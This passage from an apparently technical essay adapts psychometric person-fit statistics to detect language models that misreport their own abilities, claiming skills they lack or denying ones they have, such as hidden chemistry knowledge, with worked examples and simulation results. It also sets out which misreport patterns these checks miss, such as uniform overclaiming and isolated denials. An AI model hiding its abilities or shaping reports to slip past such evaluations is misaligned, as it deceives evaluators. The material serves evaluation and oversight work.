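Set A differs from the pattern on two prompts. Two departures are ordinary for a model that says yes to each prompt as often as it succeeds on it, although a no on the easiest prompt is a little unusual. For a model that applies a strict 50% threshold, even one departure would be anomalous. An analyst who assumes the wrong rule could mistake an honest model for a dishonest one, or the reverse.

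A modified 2PL covers both rules:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b − c)))

Here k sets how sharply the answers switch from yes to no, and c is the safety margin, in logits, that the model applies before answering yes. With k = 1 and c = 0, the yes rate equals the success rate. A very large k gives a sharp threshold, at a 50% chance of success when c = 0. A model that answers yes only above an 80% chance of success has a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 logits. In the example, it would answer yes to only the first two prompts, and the evaluator would count three underclaims that result only from its safety margin.

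Barkan and colleagues provide some evidence that language models use thresholds. In their contract experiment, they grouped decisions by how much money a model had made so far, then found the stated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. Every model was also risk-averse, meaning it would risk losing a dollar to gain one only at better than even odds. But the models stated the chance of success and made the decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed the number they had just written. The stated chances were also too high, so the thresholds can't be read as real chances of success.

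A model's yes rate can equal its success rate without the model answering at random. Suppose ten prompts each have a predicted success of 0.7, and the model can always solve seven of them and never the other three. If it predicts every result correctly, it will say yes to exactly those seven, so its reports will be identical to its results and follow the same IRT model. Reports change more sharply with difficulty than results do when a model relies only on how hard tasks are in general and says yes to those below a threshold. This is a real possibility, given the evidence that models have similar estimates of which tasks are hard and little information about their own peculiarities.

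The evaluator can state the rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer yes only if it would succeed more than half the time. The evaluator can also ask for a percentage and apply a single threshold to every model. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate k and c from the reports of reference models, if there is some reason to trust them. The calculations on the ten prompts assume k = 1 and c = 0.

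### Scoring matches and mismatches

If every cell has a measured result, the evaluator can skip the predictions and score each cell 1 if the report matches the result and 0 if it doesn't. The three sets of reports become 0111101111, 0011100111 and 1111100011. If the results are reliable, every 0 is a misreport, and the evaluator can list those prompts without using any statistics.

Fitting an IRT model to these scores works less well. Suppose an AI model succeeds on a prompt with probability P and says yes with the same probability, independently of the result. Then the report and the result match with probability P² + (1 − P)². In the example, this is 0.83 on the easiest and hardest prompts but 0.51 on the two in the middle. An honest model therefore produces most of its mismatches near the limit of its ability. On a prompt of medium difficulty, very weak models usually say no and fail,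 very strong ones usually say yes and succeed, and the models in between often don't match. The chance of a match falls and then rises with ability, whereas in the Rasch model and the 2PL it keeps rising.

Match scores also combine overclaims and underclaims. Subtracting the result from the report separates them, because an overclaim becomes +1 and an underclaim −1. Tiffin and Paton calculated a similar score with the signs reversed and averaged it for each candidate. They point out that candidates who get more questions wrong have more chances to look overconfident, so the average partly measures ability. Averaging also hides selective misreporting. In sets A and B, the overclaims and underclaims cancel, so the average is zero, as it would be for a model with no false reports.

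### Modelling reports and results together

A joint IRT model uses both matrices at once and gives each language model two abilities, θ for what it can do and φ for what it claims:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ − b + s)))

Each prompt has its own shift s, which is positive if models in general say yes more often than their results justify and negative if they say yes less often. The analyst has to fix the average of s at zero, because adding 1 to every s and subtracting 1 from every φ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. General overclaiming then appears as the difference between φ and θ, which is about 1.9 for set C and zero for sets A and B. These equations again assume that yes rates follow success rates, but the analyst can add the sharpness k to the second equation.

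φ and θ may differ greatly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models on a memory task, the odds of reporting higher confidence differed about 40-fold (3.7 logits) between models. Once the analysis controlled for the other factors, whether the model was right on a trial didn't predict its confidence. Without a separate φ for each model, an analyst could easily mistake these differences in style for misreports on particular prompts.

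Psychometricians have modelled confidence and accuracy together for years. In *A Study of Confidence and Accuracy Using the Rasch Modeling Procedures*, Paek, Lee and colleagues (2008) fitted a Rasch model with separate dimensions for confidence and accuracy to data from two English tests. The confidence dimension explained 45% of the variation in accuracy on one test and 52% on the other, so the two were related but not interchangeable.

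They also proposed a simpler index for single questions, which Batty (2013) explains step by step in *Applying the Paek et al. method for calculating over- and under-confidence*. At each level of ability, the analyst subtracts the Rasch probability of success from the average confidence, then averages the differences, giving more weight to levels with more people. Batty applied it to 199 Japanese learners of English, who had to choose between *speak*, *talk*, *say* and *tell* in 20 sentences. The learners were overconfident on all five sentences about *talk*, by between 0.23 and 0.48. But on the sentence with the largest gap, the 2PL discrimination was only 0.08, so strong learners did hardly better than weak ones. Batty concluded that this gap was essentially impossible to interpret.

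The index also depends on how the analyst turns ratings into probabilities. Batty divided ratings on a 1-to-3 scale by 3, so a learner who chose "not confident" counted as expecting a 33% chance of success. Some of the apparent overconfidence on hard sentences could come from this conversion.

The fingerprint study has the most complete human counterpart of the joint model. Examiners judged the prints and rated the difficulty of each comparison on a five-point scale. Luby and colleagues modelled correct answers with the Rasch model and the ratings with g(θ − b) + h + f, where g links the ratings to the expected chance of success, h is an examiner's tendency to overstate difficulty, and f is a comparison's tendency to have its difficulty overstated. Many values of h and f clearly differed from zero. Examiners who rated the comparisons as hard were no less accurate, so h seems to reflect a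 reporting habit rather than skill. Adding the ratings barely changed the estimates of proficiency and difficulty, which suggests that an analyst can include self-reports without distorting the measurement of ability.

The joint model has no parameter for one AI model's report on one prompt, so a misreport there appears only as a residual, after the analyst has allowed for the AI model's general tendency and the prompt's shift. Luby and colleagues suggest that an analyst might use such a residual to flag indecision. In their example, an examiner called a comparison inconclusive when the decision model gave that answer a probability of 0.20 and the correct answer 0.78, although an answer with a one-in-five chance is weak evidence.

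Luby and colleagues also assume that ratings and results are independent once their model accounts for ability, difficulty and reporting habits. Self-knowledge about a particular prompt breaks this assumption. If a language model knows that it fails on one easy task, its "no" and its failure are linked for a reason that θ, b, φ and s don't capture. An analyst could allow for this by adding a term that links each report to the result in the same cell. With only one attempt per cell, however, that term would mix the model's self-knowledge with chance, which is another reason to repeat both the self-report and the task.

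## Testing whether a model's whole set of reports is unusual

The best-known person-fit statistic is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in the 1980s. It measures whether a test taker's answers, taken together, are less likely than is typical for someone of the same ability.

### Calculating l_z

Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, set out the calculation. The first step is the log-likelihood of the row, which replaces the product of the answers' probabilities with a sum of logarithms:

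l = Σ [X ln(P) + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

X is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and P is the predicted probability of a yes. In the ten-prompt example, at θ = 0, a yes to prompt 1 adds ln(0.905), or −0.10, while a no adds ln(0.095), or −2.35. The terms for the ten answers in set A add up to −5.45.

That number means little until the analyst knows what total to expect. The second step therefore averages over both possible answers to each prompt:

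E = Σ [P ln(P) + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Prompt 1 contributes 0.905 × (−0.10) + 0.095 × (−2.35), or −0.31, and all ten prompts together give −5.15. The third step is the variance of l:

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

In the Rasch model, the logarithm in this formula is just θ − b. Prompt 1 contributes 0.086 × 2.25², or 0.44, while prompt 5, which lies close to the model's ability, contributes only 0.02. The total is 2.46, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.57. The last step is to standardise the difference:

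l_z = (l − E) / √V

Set A has an l_z of (−5.45 + 5.15)/1.57, or −0.19. A negative value means the row is less likely than usual. If l_z followed the standard normal distribution, 5% of honest rows would fall below −1.645, so analysts often use that value as a cutoff.

By this standard, set A is unremarkable, even though the AI model denies that it can do the easiest task. Some disorder is normal under the IRT model. A row with yeses on exactly the five easiest prompts gets an l_z of +1.40 because it is more orderly than most honest reports would be, and the denial in set A only offsets that extra order. Set B, which has denials on the two easiest prompts, gets −1.78 and barely crosses the cutoff.

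Adding prompts makes a single misreport even harder to detect, and it helps only when the number of misreports grows too. Changing a yes to a no on the easiest prompt always lowers l by 2.25, but the standard deviation of l grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The change therefore lowers l_z by 1.43 in a row of ten prompts and by 0.14 in a row of 1,000 with the same mix of difficulties. In the longer row, an otherwise honest model would have to deny that it can do about a dozen of the very easy tasks to have a 50% chance of being flagged.

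### Why uniform overclaiming escapes

Set C contains three overclaims, yet its l_z is −0.03 at the model's measured ability of θ = 0. The predicted probability of a yes on those three prompts is between 0.22 and 0.44, so none of the false yeses is very surprising. An analyst who has only the reports would estimate the model's ability from its eight yeses, which gives θ = 1.94. At that ability l_z rises to +0.91, which makes the overclaims even harder to detect.

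The evaluator can catch this kind of misreporting by comparing the model's eight yeses with the five that its measured ability predicts. If that ability is known to be 0, the number of yeses has a variance of Σ P(1 − P) = 1.70 and a standard deviation of 1.30. The excess is then (8 − 5)/1.30 = 2.30 standard deviations, which is clear evidence of overclaiming.

But the evaluator usually knows the model's ability only from its attempts, and five successes in ten could be bad luck. If reports and results have the same predicted probabilities and are otherwise independent, the difference between the two totals has twice the variance, 3.40, and a standard deviation of 1.84. The excess of 3 yeses is then 3/1.84 = 1.63 standard deviations, just short of the one-sided 5% cutoff. With 100 prompts in the same proportions and 30 extra yeses, the excess would be 5.1 standard deviations.

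When each prompt has a measured result, overclaims and underclaims can also be compared without an IRT model. If a model answers yes on each prompt as often as it succeeds, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely. The chance that three mismatches are all overclaims is then 1 in 8, so the evidence from set C is weaker than the normal approximation suggests. Both comparisons assume that the model applies no safety margin before it answers yes.

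### Correcting for estimated ability

An analyst who estimates θ from the same reports can't compare an uncorrected l_z with the standard normal distribution. The estimate is fitted to the reports, so the row looks more ordinary than it would at the model's true ability. l_z therefore varies less than a standard normal variable, however long the row is, and too few misfitting rows cross the cutoff.

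Snijders published a correction in 2001, and the corrected statistic is called l_z*. Sinharay derives it more simply, in a paper whose corrected version dates from October 2026. The derivation starts by rewriting l − E as a weighted sum of residuals:

W = Σ (X − P) w, with w = ln(P / (1 − P))

Replacing the true θ with an estimate changes W by approximately −(estimate − θ) × Σ P′w, where P′ is the slope of the success curve at θ. The estimation error and W depend on the same answers, so part of the variation in W cancels out. The variance that remains is:

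V* = V − Var(estimate) × (Σ P′w)²

The new statistic, l_z*, is W/√V*. In the Rasch model, P′ is P(1 − P), and the variance of the ability estimate is about 1/Σ P(1 − P). The formula subtracts a square, which is why earlier simulations always found l_z too narrow. The amount subtracted also grows as θ moves towards either end of the difficulty range.

In the example, the correction is zero at θ = 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel, but it matters when a model claims many abilities. Set D, a fourth set of reports, has a yes for every prompt except the easiest and the hardest. Like set C, it has eight yeses and an estimated ability of 1.94. Its l_z is −1.57, which doesn't reach the cutoff. The correction reduces the variance from 2.60 to 1.47, which gives an l_z* of −2.08, past the cutoff. Since most language models claim too much, an evaluator who used plain l_z would often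 lose power.

The correction changes sign if the analyst estimates θ from the measured results and then tests the reports against that estimate. The error in θ no longer depends on the reports, so it adds variation to W. At θ = 1.94, with ten attempts, the variance would rise from 2.60 to about 3.72. Software for l_z* calculates the variance as if θ were estimated from the row under test, so using an estimate from the attempts would make the variance far too small and produce too many false alarms.

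### Correcting for short rows

Even with the right variance, l_z* isn't normally distributed when the row is short. It has a long tail of low values, because one unexpected answer to a very easy or very hard prompt can lower the likelihood a lot. This tail produces extra false alarms, especially at strict cutoffs.

Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, combined Snijders's correction with three older adjustments for this skewness. They recommend the one based on the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a standard way of adjusting a normal approximation, for significance levels below 10%:

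corrected l_z* = l_z* − γ(l_z*² − 1) / 12

Here γ is the skewness of the statistic, which the analyst calculates from the predicted probabilities. It is −0.77 for set B and −1.04 for set D. The statistic for set B moves from −1.78 to −1.64 and no longer crosses the cutoff of −1.645. The statistic for set D moves from −2.08 to −1.79 and still crosses it.

Under the Rasch model, the analyst can check these values exactly, because θ cancels out of any comparison between rows with the same number of yeses. Among all rows with five yeses, those at least as unlikely as set B have a combined probability of 5.5%. The corresponding probability for set D, among rows with eight yeses, is 4.8%. The normal distribution gives 3.7% and 1.9% without the skewness correction, and 5.0% and 3.7% with it, so the corrected values are closer but still slightly too low. This exact check isn't available for the 2PL,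 where the estimate of θ depends on which prompts got a yes.

Sinharay measured the false-positive rate of l_z* on simulated exams, using 1,000 data sets of 1,000 honest test takers for each exam length. With the usual maximum likelihood estimate of ability, l_z* at the 1% level flagged 1.7% of test takers on a 12-question exam, 1.5% on 36 questions and 1.3% on 72. At the 5% level, it flagged 5.8%, 5.2% and 5.0%.

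Sinharay also found that an adjustment to the mean of l_z*, which textbooks and software had adopted from Snijders's paper, is unnecessary. Dropping it and switching to Warm's weighted likelihood estimate of ability lowered the false-positive rate at the 1% level to between 1.1% and 1.2% for all three lengths. The remaining errors are small compared with those a badly fitting IRT model could cause.

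### How much misreporting l_z detects

Gorney and colleagues also measured how often the statistics detect real misfit. They simulated one million answer sheets for each of three test lengths and made a tenth of the test takers behave abnormally. Some guessed on the easiest questions and had a 20% chance of getting each one right, like a model that denies having easy abilities. Others had seen the hardest questions in advance and had a 90% chance of getting each one right, like a model that claims to have hard ones. The table shows the share of these abnormal test takers that the fully corrected l_z* detected at the 5% level.

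| Simulated behaviour | 12 questions | 36 questions | 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on the easiest sixth | 32% | 64% | 82% |
| Guessing on the easiest third | 38% | 69% | 84% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest sixth | 21% | 49% | 75% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest third | 40% | 73% | 89% |

On the inflated scores, plain l_z detected 55% of the test takers who knew the hardest sixth of 72 questions, while the corrected statistic detected 75%.

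These figures are probably optimistic for language models, because the simulated misbehaviour affected exactly the questions where it was most surprising and the item parameters were known. On the longer tests, doubling the share of easy questions affected raised detection very little. One likely reason is that wrong answers lower the ability estimate, which makes further wrong answers look less surprising. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* addresses this problem by re-estimating ability in repeated steps.

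Armstrong and colleagues spread the misbehaviour over random questions instead. They simulated a 121-question test with difficulties from −2.7 to 2.7 and treated each test taker's ability as known. For test takers with an ability of 0, marking 36 random questions as correct changed about 15 answers on average, and l_z detected 52% of these inflated sets of answers at the 5% level. Lowered scores were easier to detect. Giving test takers only a 20% chance of success on 18 random questions changed about 10 answers, and l_z detected 84% of these sets.

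On an easy test, l_z can flag altered rows less often than honest ones. When all the difficulties were between −2.7 and −1, l_z flagged 0.6% of test takers who had 36 random questions marked correct, compared with 5% of honest test takers. Under the IRT model, test takers with an ability of 0 are likely to miss a few easy questions, so marking those questions correct makes their rows more likely than usual and raises l_z. Similarly, an overclaim on a prompt where the IRT model already predicts a yes will make a model's reports look more honest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a two-sided test, which also flags unusually high values, could help in some of these cases.

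Detection also depends heavily on discrimination. On the full range of difficulties, with 36 questions marked correct and an ability of 0, l_z detected 82% of inflated rows when discriminations averaged 1.5 but only 8% when they averaged 0.5. An evaluator whose prompts separate strong from weak models poorly can therefore expect l_z to detect few inflated rows, even with over 100 prompts.

Results on a real exam were worse than in most of the simulations. Gorney and colleagues analysed a 170-question licensing test taken by 1,644 people, of whom the testing organisation had identified 48 as likely cheats. At the 1% level, the corrected l_z* flagged 27% of the likely cheats and 11.5% of everyone else. That is about 13 likely cheats and 184 other people, so only about one in 15 of those flagged was a likely cheat identified by the organisation. Some of the others may have cheated without being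 caught or answered oddly for a different reason, but an evaluator should expect many flagged rows to have innocent explanations.

### Statistics that don't need an ability estimate

Several simpler statistics use only the order of the prompts or the answers of other models. *Package 'PerFit'* (Tendeiro, 2025), the manual for a person-fit package in R, describes the oldest kind, which counts Guttman errors. The analyst ranks the prompts from easiest to hardest by how many reference models answered yes to each. A Guttman error is any pair of prompts where the model answers no to the easier prompt and yes to the harder one.

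A model with S yeses on n prompts can have at most S(n − S) errors, and dividing its number of errors by this maximum gives a score from 0 to 1. In set A, the no to prompt 1 forms an error with each of the five yeses, so the score is 5/25, or 0.20. Set B has 10 errors and scores 0.40, set D has 8 of a possible 16 and scores 0.50, and set C scores 0.

Like Sato's caution index, this count ignores how far apart two prompts are in difficulty. U3, which the Dutch psychologist Henk van der Flier introduced in 1980, weights each prompt by the log-odds of a yes among the reference models, w = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share that said yes:

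U3 = (M − Σ Xw) / (M − m)

M is the sum of the weights for the S easiest prompts, and m is the sum for the S hardest. U3 is 0 for a perfectly ordered row and 1 for a perfectly reversed one. In the example, the difficulties are evenly spaced, so U3 equals the Guttman score for all four sets if the shares match the predicted probabilities at θ = 0. A real set would have many prompts of similar difficulty, and swapping reports between them would barely change U3.

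H^T, from Klaas Sijtsma, compares the model's row directly with every other row:

H^T = Σ (s − y₁y₂) / Σ (min(y₁, y₂) − y₁y₂)

Each sum runs over the other models, y₁ and y₂ are the shares of prompts to which the two models say yes, and s is the share to which both say yes. The numerator adds up the covariances between the rows, and the denominator is the largest possible value of that sum. H^T is 1 when the model's yeses overlap with the other models' as much as their totals allow, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If every reference model said yes to exactly the five easiest prompts, H^T would be 0.60 for set A, 0.20 for set B, 1 for set C and 0 for set D.

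### Infit and outfit

Users of the Rasch model mostly rely on two other statistics, both based on squared residuals:

outfit = (1/n) Σ (X − P)² / (P(1 − P))

infit = Σ (X − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 for a typical honest row. Higher values indicate erratic answers, and lower values indicate answers that are more predictable than expected. Outfit divides each squared residual by its own variance, so one very surprising answer can dominate it. Infit divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of their variances, which gives more weight to prompts near the model's ability.

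Winsteps' *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics* shows how outfit and infit differ on typical rows of responses. A test taker who carelessly misses one very easy question has an outfit of 3.8 but an infit of 1.0. A run of failures on moderately easy questions followed by successes on harder ones, labeled special knowledge, gives an outfit of 0.9 and an infit of 1.3. Outfit is therefore better for detecting isolated denials of easy tasks, while infit is better for detecting a block of odd reports in the middle of the difficulty range.

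The four sets of reports show how much the choice of statistic matters. The table gives each statistic's value at the ability estimated from the reports alone.

| Statistic | Reports A | Reports B | Reports C | Reports D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of yeses | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated ability | 0 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| l_z | −0.19 | −1.78 | 0.91 | −1.57 |
| l_z* | −0.19 | −1.78 | 1.21 | −2.08 |
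| l_z* corrected for skewness | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.25 | −1.79 |
| Guttman errors as a share of the maximum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outfit | 1.35 | 2.07 | 0.32 | 6.9 |
| Infit | 0.99 | 1.62 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

Plain l_z and infit rank set B as the most unusual row, while the other statistics rank set D first. The denial in set D affects outfit far more than any other statistic, because a model with an estimated ability of 1.94 should answer no to prompt 1 only about 1.5% of the time. No statistic in the table flags set C, which has more overclaims than A or B.

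### Choosing a statistic

H^T has often outperformed other person-fit statistics in simulations. *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* (Linacre, 2012) quotes a 2003 study by George Karabatsos that compared 36 such statistics and found H^T the best overall. H^T was also among the best for each of five kinds of aberrant test taker and for short, medium and long tests. Karabatsos recommended flagging rows with an H^T below 0.22. Linacre doubts that one cutoff suits every data set and suggests running a small simulation to find the right cutoff for the data at hand.

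H^T does less well under some conditions. In a comparison with four Rasch-based statistics, it was much better at detecting aberrant rows on tests of 20 and 30 questions, but not on tests of 10. Sinharay (2017), in *How to Compare Parametric and Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics Using Real Data*, found that neither H^T nor a popular IRT-based statistic was clearly better. H^T may be better at detecting simulated cheating than the mixture of odd behaviour in real exams.

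For language models, the choice of statistic depends mainly on the reference data. H^T doesn't need the estimates of difficulty and discrimination that l_z* does, but it measures agreement with the other models, so a model that reports its abilities more accurately than they do can get a low score. Unusual rows among the reference models are also a problem. *The influence of the presence of deviant item score patterns* reports that a standardised version of U3 had less power when the sample used to estimate item parameters contained more misfitting rows.

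PerFit calculates l_z, l_z*, Guttman errors, U3 and H^T. According to Tendeiro's manual, PerFit's l_z functions fit a 2PL to the supplied matrix unless the user provides item parameters, so an evaluator should pass in estimates from the reference models. These estimates can come from mirt, a general IRT package for R that has its own function for l_z, infit and outfit. The R package aberrance covers person misfit and other signs of test fraud, and Gorney and colleagues print the code for their corrections. PerFit sets aside rows that are all yes or all no, so the evaluator has to compare totals to find models that claim everything.

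These statistics all test for misfit of any kind, and a test aimed at a particular suspicion can be more powerful. An evaluator who suspects that a model hides its knowledge of chemistry can estimate the model's claimed ability separately on the chemistry prompts and on the rest, then test whether the two estimates differ. Sinharay recommends a likelihood ratio statistic for problems like this. The evaluator must choose the group of prompts before looking at the reports, because a long set of reports will always contain some group on which the model seems to claim too little.

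## Narrowing the search to single prompts

A flag from l_z or H^T applies to a model's whole row of reports, so the evaluator still has to work out which reports to check. The evaluator can start with the most surprising answers in the row, but a single yes or no rarely supports a firm conclusion. Testing several prompts together or asking about the same prompt many times can give stronger evidence.

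### The residual of one answer

Analysts usually rank single answers by the standardised residual, which divides the residual by its standard deviation:

z = (X − P) / √(P(1 − P))

In set A of the ten-prompt example, the model denies that it can do the easiest task, although the predicted probability of a yes is 0.905. The standardised residual is −0.905/0.294, or −3.08. Under a normal distribution, a value this low would have a probability of about 0.001, but the IRT model gives that "no" a probability of 0.095, about 90 times higher.

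The normal table is misleading here because the residual on this prompt has only two possible values, −3.08 for a no and 0.32 for a yes. In the Rasch model, an unexpected answer to a prompt d logits from the AI model's ability has a residual of size exp(d/2). A large residual therefore means only that the prompt was far from the AI model's ability and the AI model gave the less likely answer.

Analysts often flag residuals beyond ±1.96, assuming that 5% of honest answers fall outside that range. For yes-or-no answers, this cutoff flags every answer with a predicted probability below 1/(1 + 1.96²), or 0.21. At θ = 0, it cannot flag any answer to the six middle prompts, but it flags an honest model 15% of the time on prompts 2 and 9, and 10% of the time on prompts 1 and 10. These rates average just under 5% across the ten prompts, so the overall false-positive rate looks right even though the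 rate for each prompt is wrong.

### How surprising one answer can be

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as surprising as the one observed. For one yes-or-no answer, it can't be lower than the predicted probability of that answer, so the denial in set A can't have a p-value below 0.095, whichever statistic the analyst uses.

Testing many prompts makes this limit stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so that the chance of one or more false flags stays below 5%. With 100 prompts, a single answer can be flagged only if its probability is below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Under the Rasch model, the prompt must then lie at least ln(0.9995/0.0005), or 7.6 logits, from the model's ability. With 1,000 prompts, the distance grows to 9.9 logits. The most extreme prompts in the example are only 2.25 logits away. Under the 2PL, a discrimination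 of 2 halves the required distance for 100 prompts to 3.8 logits, which is still farther than any prompt in the example.

Few predictions justify that much confidence anyway. Suppose a model gives a stray "no" to 1% of prompts, regardless of difficulty, because it misreads the question or the scoring script records the answer wrongly. Every denial would then have a true probability of at least 0.01, which is too high to pass the corrected test.

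Single answers can still help an evaluator decide what to check first. Suppose a model always answers "no" on 1% of the tasks as easy as prompt 1, and otherwise answers as the IRT model predicts, with a 9.5% chance of "no". The chance that a given "no" comes from that 1% of tasks is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.095), or about 10%. That is about ten times the chance for a randomly chosen prompt of the same difficulty, but about nine in ten of these "no" answers would still be ordinary variation.

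### Residuals in questionnaires

Psychologists have used residuals to explain why a person's questionnaire fits badly. A rating from 0 to 4 can be further from its expected value than a yes or no can, so the method should work better on questionnaires that use such ratings. Conijn (2013), in *Detecting and explaining person misfit in non-cognitive measurement*, tested it on a questionnaire about symptoms and daily functioning completed by 2,906 Dutch psychiatric outpatients. Conijn used a version of l_z to find the misfitting questionnaires, then standardised residuals to find the odd answers within them.

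In simulations based on the same questionnaire, Conijn replaced some of the 41 usable answers with random ones and counted an answer as deviant if this changed it by at least two points on the five-point scale. With cutoffs of ±1.96, the residuals detected 34% to 54% of the deviant answers, depending on the subscale, when 10 answers were random, but only 20% to 38% when 30 were random. Lowering the cutoffs to ±1.64 raised these rates to 47–66% and 32–50%, with false alarms on 6% to 11% of the other answers.

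The residuals almost entirely missed a general tendency to agree with statements, which resembles uniform overclaiming. With the stricter cutoffs, they detected at most 7% of the deviant answers. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate was 21% and the detection rate 1%. According to Conijn, this probably happens because the odd answers shift the estimate of the person's trait in their direction, so they look normal and the honest answers look odd.

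Residuals can be hard to interpret. One man diagnosed with adjustment disorder with depressed mood reported more sadness and suicidal thoughts than expected, but less hopelessness and low self-worth. Conijn suggests that an outside event may have caused the mood symptoms without the depressive thoughts. But all except ten of the man's answers were 0s or 4s, so a habit of choosing extreme ratings could also have produced some of these residuals.

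Conijn describes an earlier study in which Pere Ferrando used residuals on an extraversion scale. One person gave unexpectedly low ratings to items about situations where people might make fools of themselves, and Ferrando inferred that the person feared rejection. Such explanations are plausible, but the residuals alone can't confirm them. Conijn concluded that the method's usefulness for outcome questionnaires is doubtful and suggested reading the answers for unlikely combinations instead, which is feasible for 45 questions but not for thousands of prompts.

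### Leaving the tested prompt out

An analyst can reduce the bias that Conijn describes by leaving the tested prompt out when estimating ability. In set A, the estimate from all ten reports is θ = 0. Removing the denial on prompt 1 leaves five yeses on the nine harder prompts, and the estimate rises to 0.56. The probability of the denial then falls from 0.095 to 0.057, and its residual changes from −3.08 to −4.07.

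The new estimate is less precise, however, with a standard error of about 0.79 logits. Moving θ by that amount in either direction changes the probability of the denial to 0.12 or 0.03, so a p-value from such a short row is a rough guide.

In a long row, leaving out one prompt barely changes the ability estimate when the model also misreports similar prompts. Suppose a row has 100 prompts, ten at each difficulty in the example, and the model denies all ten of the easiest. Leaving out one of them raises the estimate by only about 0.05 logits, because the other nine denials still lower it. Leaving out all ten raises it to 0.56, as in the short row. An analyst who suspects a particular group of prompts should therefore leave out the whole group.

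Misfitting test takers distort difficulty estimates in the same way, as *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* points out for l_z and other traditional methods. With only a few dozen reference models, one model's odd reports can noticeably shift these estimates, so the analyst should fit the IRT model without data from the model under test.

### Person response functions

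Testing several prompts together avoids the limit on single answers. The person response function is useful for choosing the group. It shows how one test taker's probability of success changes with question difficulty. For self-reports, it shows one model's probability of saying yes. This probability should fall as the prompts get harder, and the range where it doesn't fall points to the unusual reports. David Weiss and James Lumsden proposed the idea in the 1970s, according to *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001). Researchers later interpreted a low probability of success on easy questions as carelessness and a high probability on hard ones as guessing.

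Sijtsma and Meijer estimate the curve without fitting an IRT model. They rank the questions by the share of people who answer them correctly, divide them into groups of equal size, and calculate the test taker's success rate in each group. Tendeiro's PerFit package has a function that plots the curve.

The curve is guaranteed to fall only if the prompts have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. The Rasch model ensures this, but the 2PL doesn't, because the success curves of two prompts with different discriminations cross. Take one prompt with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 0.5, and another with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. The first is easier for AI models with an ability below 0.33, and the second is easier above it. If 100 prompts all have different discriminations, their curves cross 4,950 times, once for each pair.

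Sijtsma and Meijer tested how much this matters by drawing discriminations at random between 0.8 and 1.2, and their detection rates changed by at most 0.01. This is only limited reassurance for language models, because discriminations varied about tenfold on the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed. An analyst who fits a 2PL could instead rank the prompts by their predicted probabilities at the tested model's ability. This gives the right order for that model if its ability is estimated well.

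### Testing an easy group against a harder one

To test whether a rise in the curve could be chance, Sijtsma and Meijer compare two groups of questions at a time. In their example, a test taker gets 3 of the 10 easiest questions right and 8 of the next 10. If all 20 questions were equally hard, the 11 right answers would fall at random among them. The number in the first group would then follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability of 3 or fewer is:

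[C(10, 1) C(10, 10) + C(10, 2) C(10, 9) + C(10, 3) C(10, 8)] / C(20, 11) = 5,860 / 167,960 = 0.035

The sum starts at 1 because the second group has only 10 questions, so at least one of the 11 right answers must be in the first group. The first group is in fact easier, so the true probability is below 0.035 and the test is conservative. If every question in the second group were half a logit harder than every question in the first, the exact probability under the Rasch model would be 0.008.

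The test doesn't use an ability estimate, so the misreports can't distort one. The two groups of prompts don't have to be adjacent in difficulty, as long as every prompt in one group is easier than every prompt in the other. An evaluator who suspects that a model hides its ability in chemistry could compare ten easy chemistry prompts with ten harder prompts from other subjects.

Very small groups can't give a significant result. The most extreme outcome is a no to every easier prompt and a yes to every harder one, which has a probability of 1/C(2m, m) with m prompts in each group. That is 1/6 for groups of two, 1/20 for groups of three and 1/70 for groups of four. With eight groups and seven comparisons between neighbours, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so each group needs at least five prompts.

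Sijtsma and Meijer simulated tests of 40 and 80 questions, with 3,000 test takers at each of five ability levels. To imitate carelessness, they lowered the chance of success to 25% on the easiest eighth of the questions, and they compared the two easiest groups of questions. The table shows the detection rates at the 5% level for 80 questions that follow the Rasch model, next to those of a standardised U3 applied to the whole row.

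| Ability θ | Groups of 40 | Groups of 20 | Groups of 10 | U3, whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 0.4% | 4% | 16% |
| −1 | 0% | 2% | 31% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 72% | 97% | 99.7% |

The group test worked well only when the group matched the affected questions. At an ability of 0, doubling the group from 10 to 20, so that half its questions were normal, cut the detection rate from 66% to 8%. An evaluator rarely knows in advance which prompts a model misreports, so detection rates in practice will probably be lower than those for groups of 10. Detection was also poor at low abilities, where failures on easy questions are less surprising. Similarly, false denials are harder to detect in a model that claims few abilities.

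U3 did better than the group test throughout the table, but the group test sometimes did better when the questions were closer together in difficulty. In another simulation, even the strongest test takers had at most an 80% chance of success on any question, and weak ones could guess the easier questions fairly often. At an ability of 2, the group test with groups of 10 detected 67% of careless test takers, while U3 detected 45%. Language models that sometimes fail tasks well within their ability may have a similar ceiling.

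### From the whole row to a group

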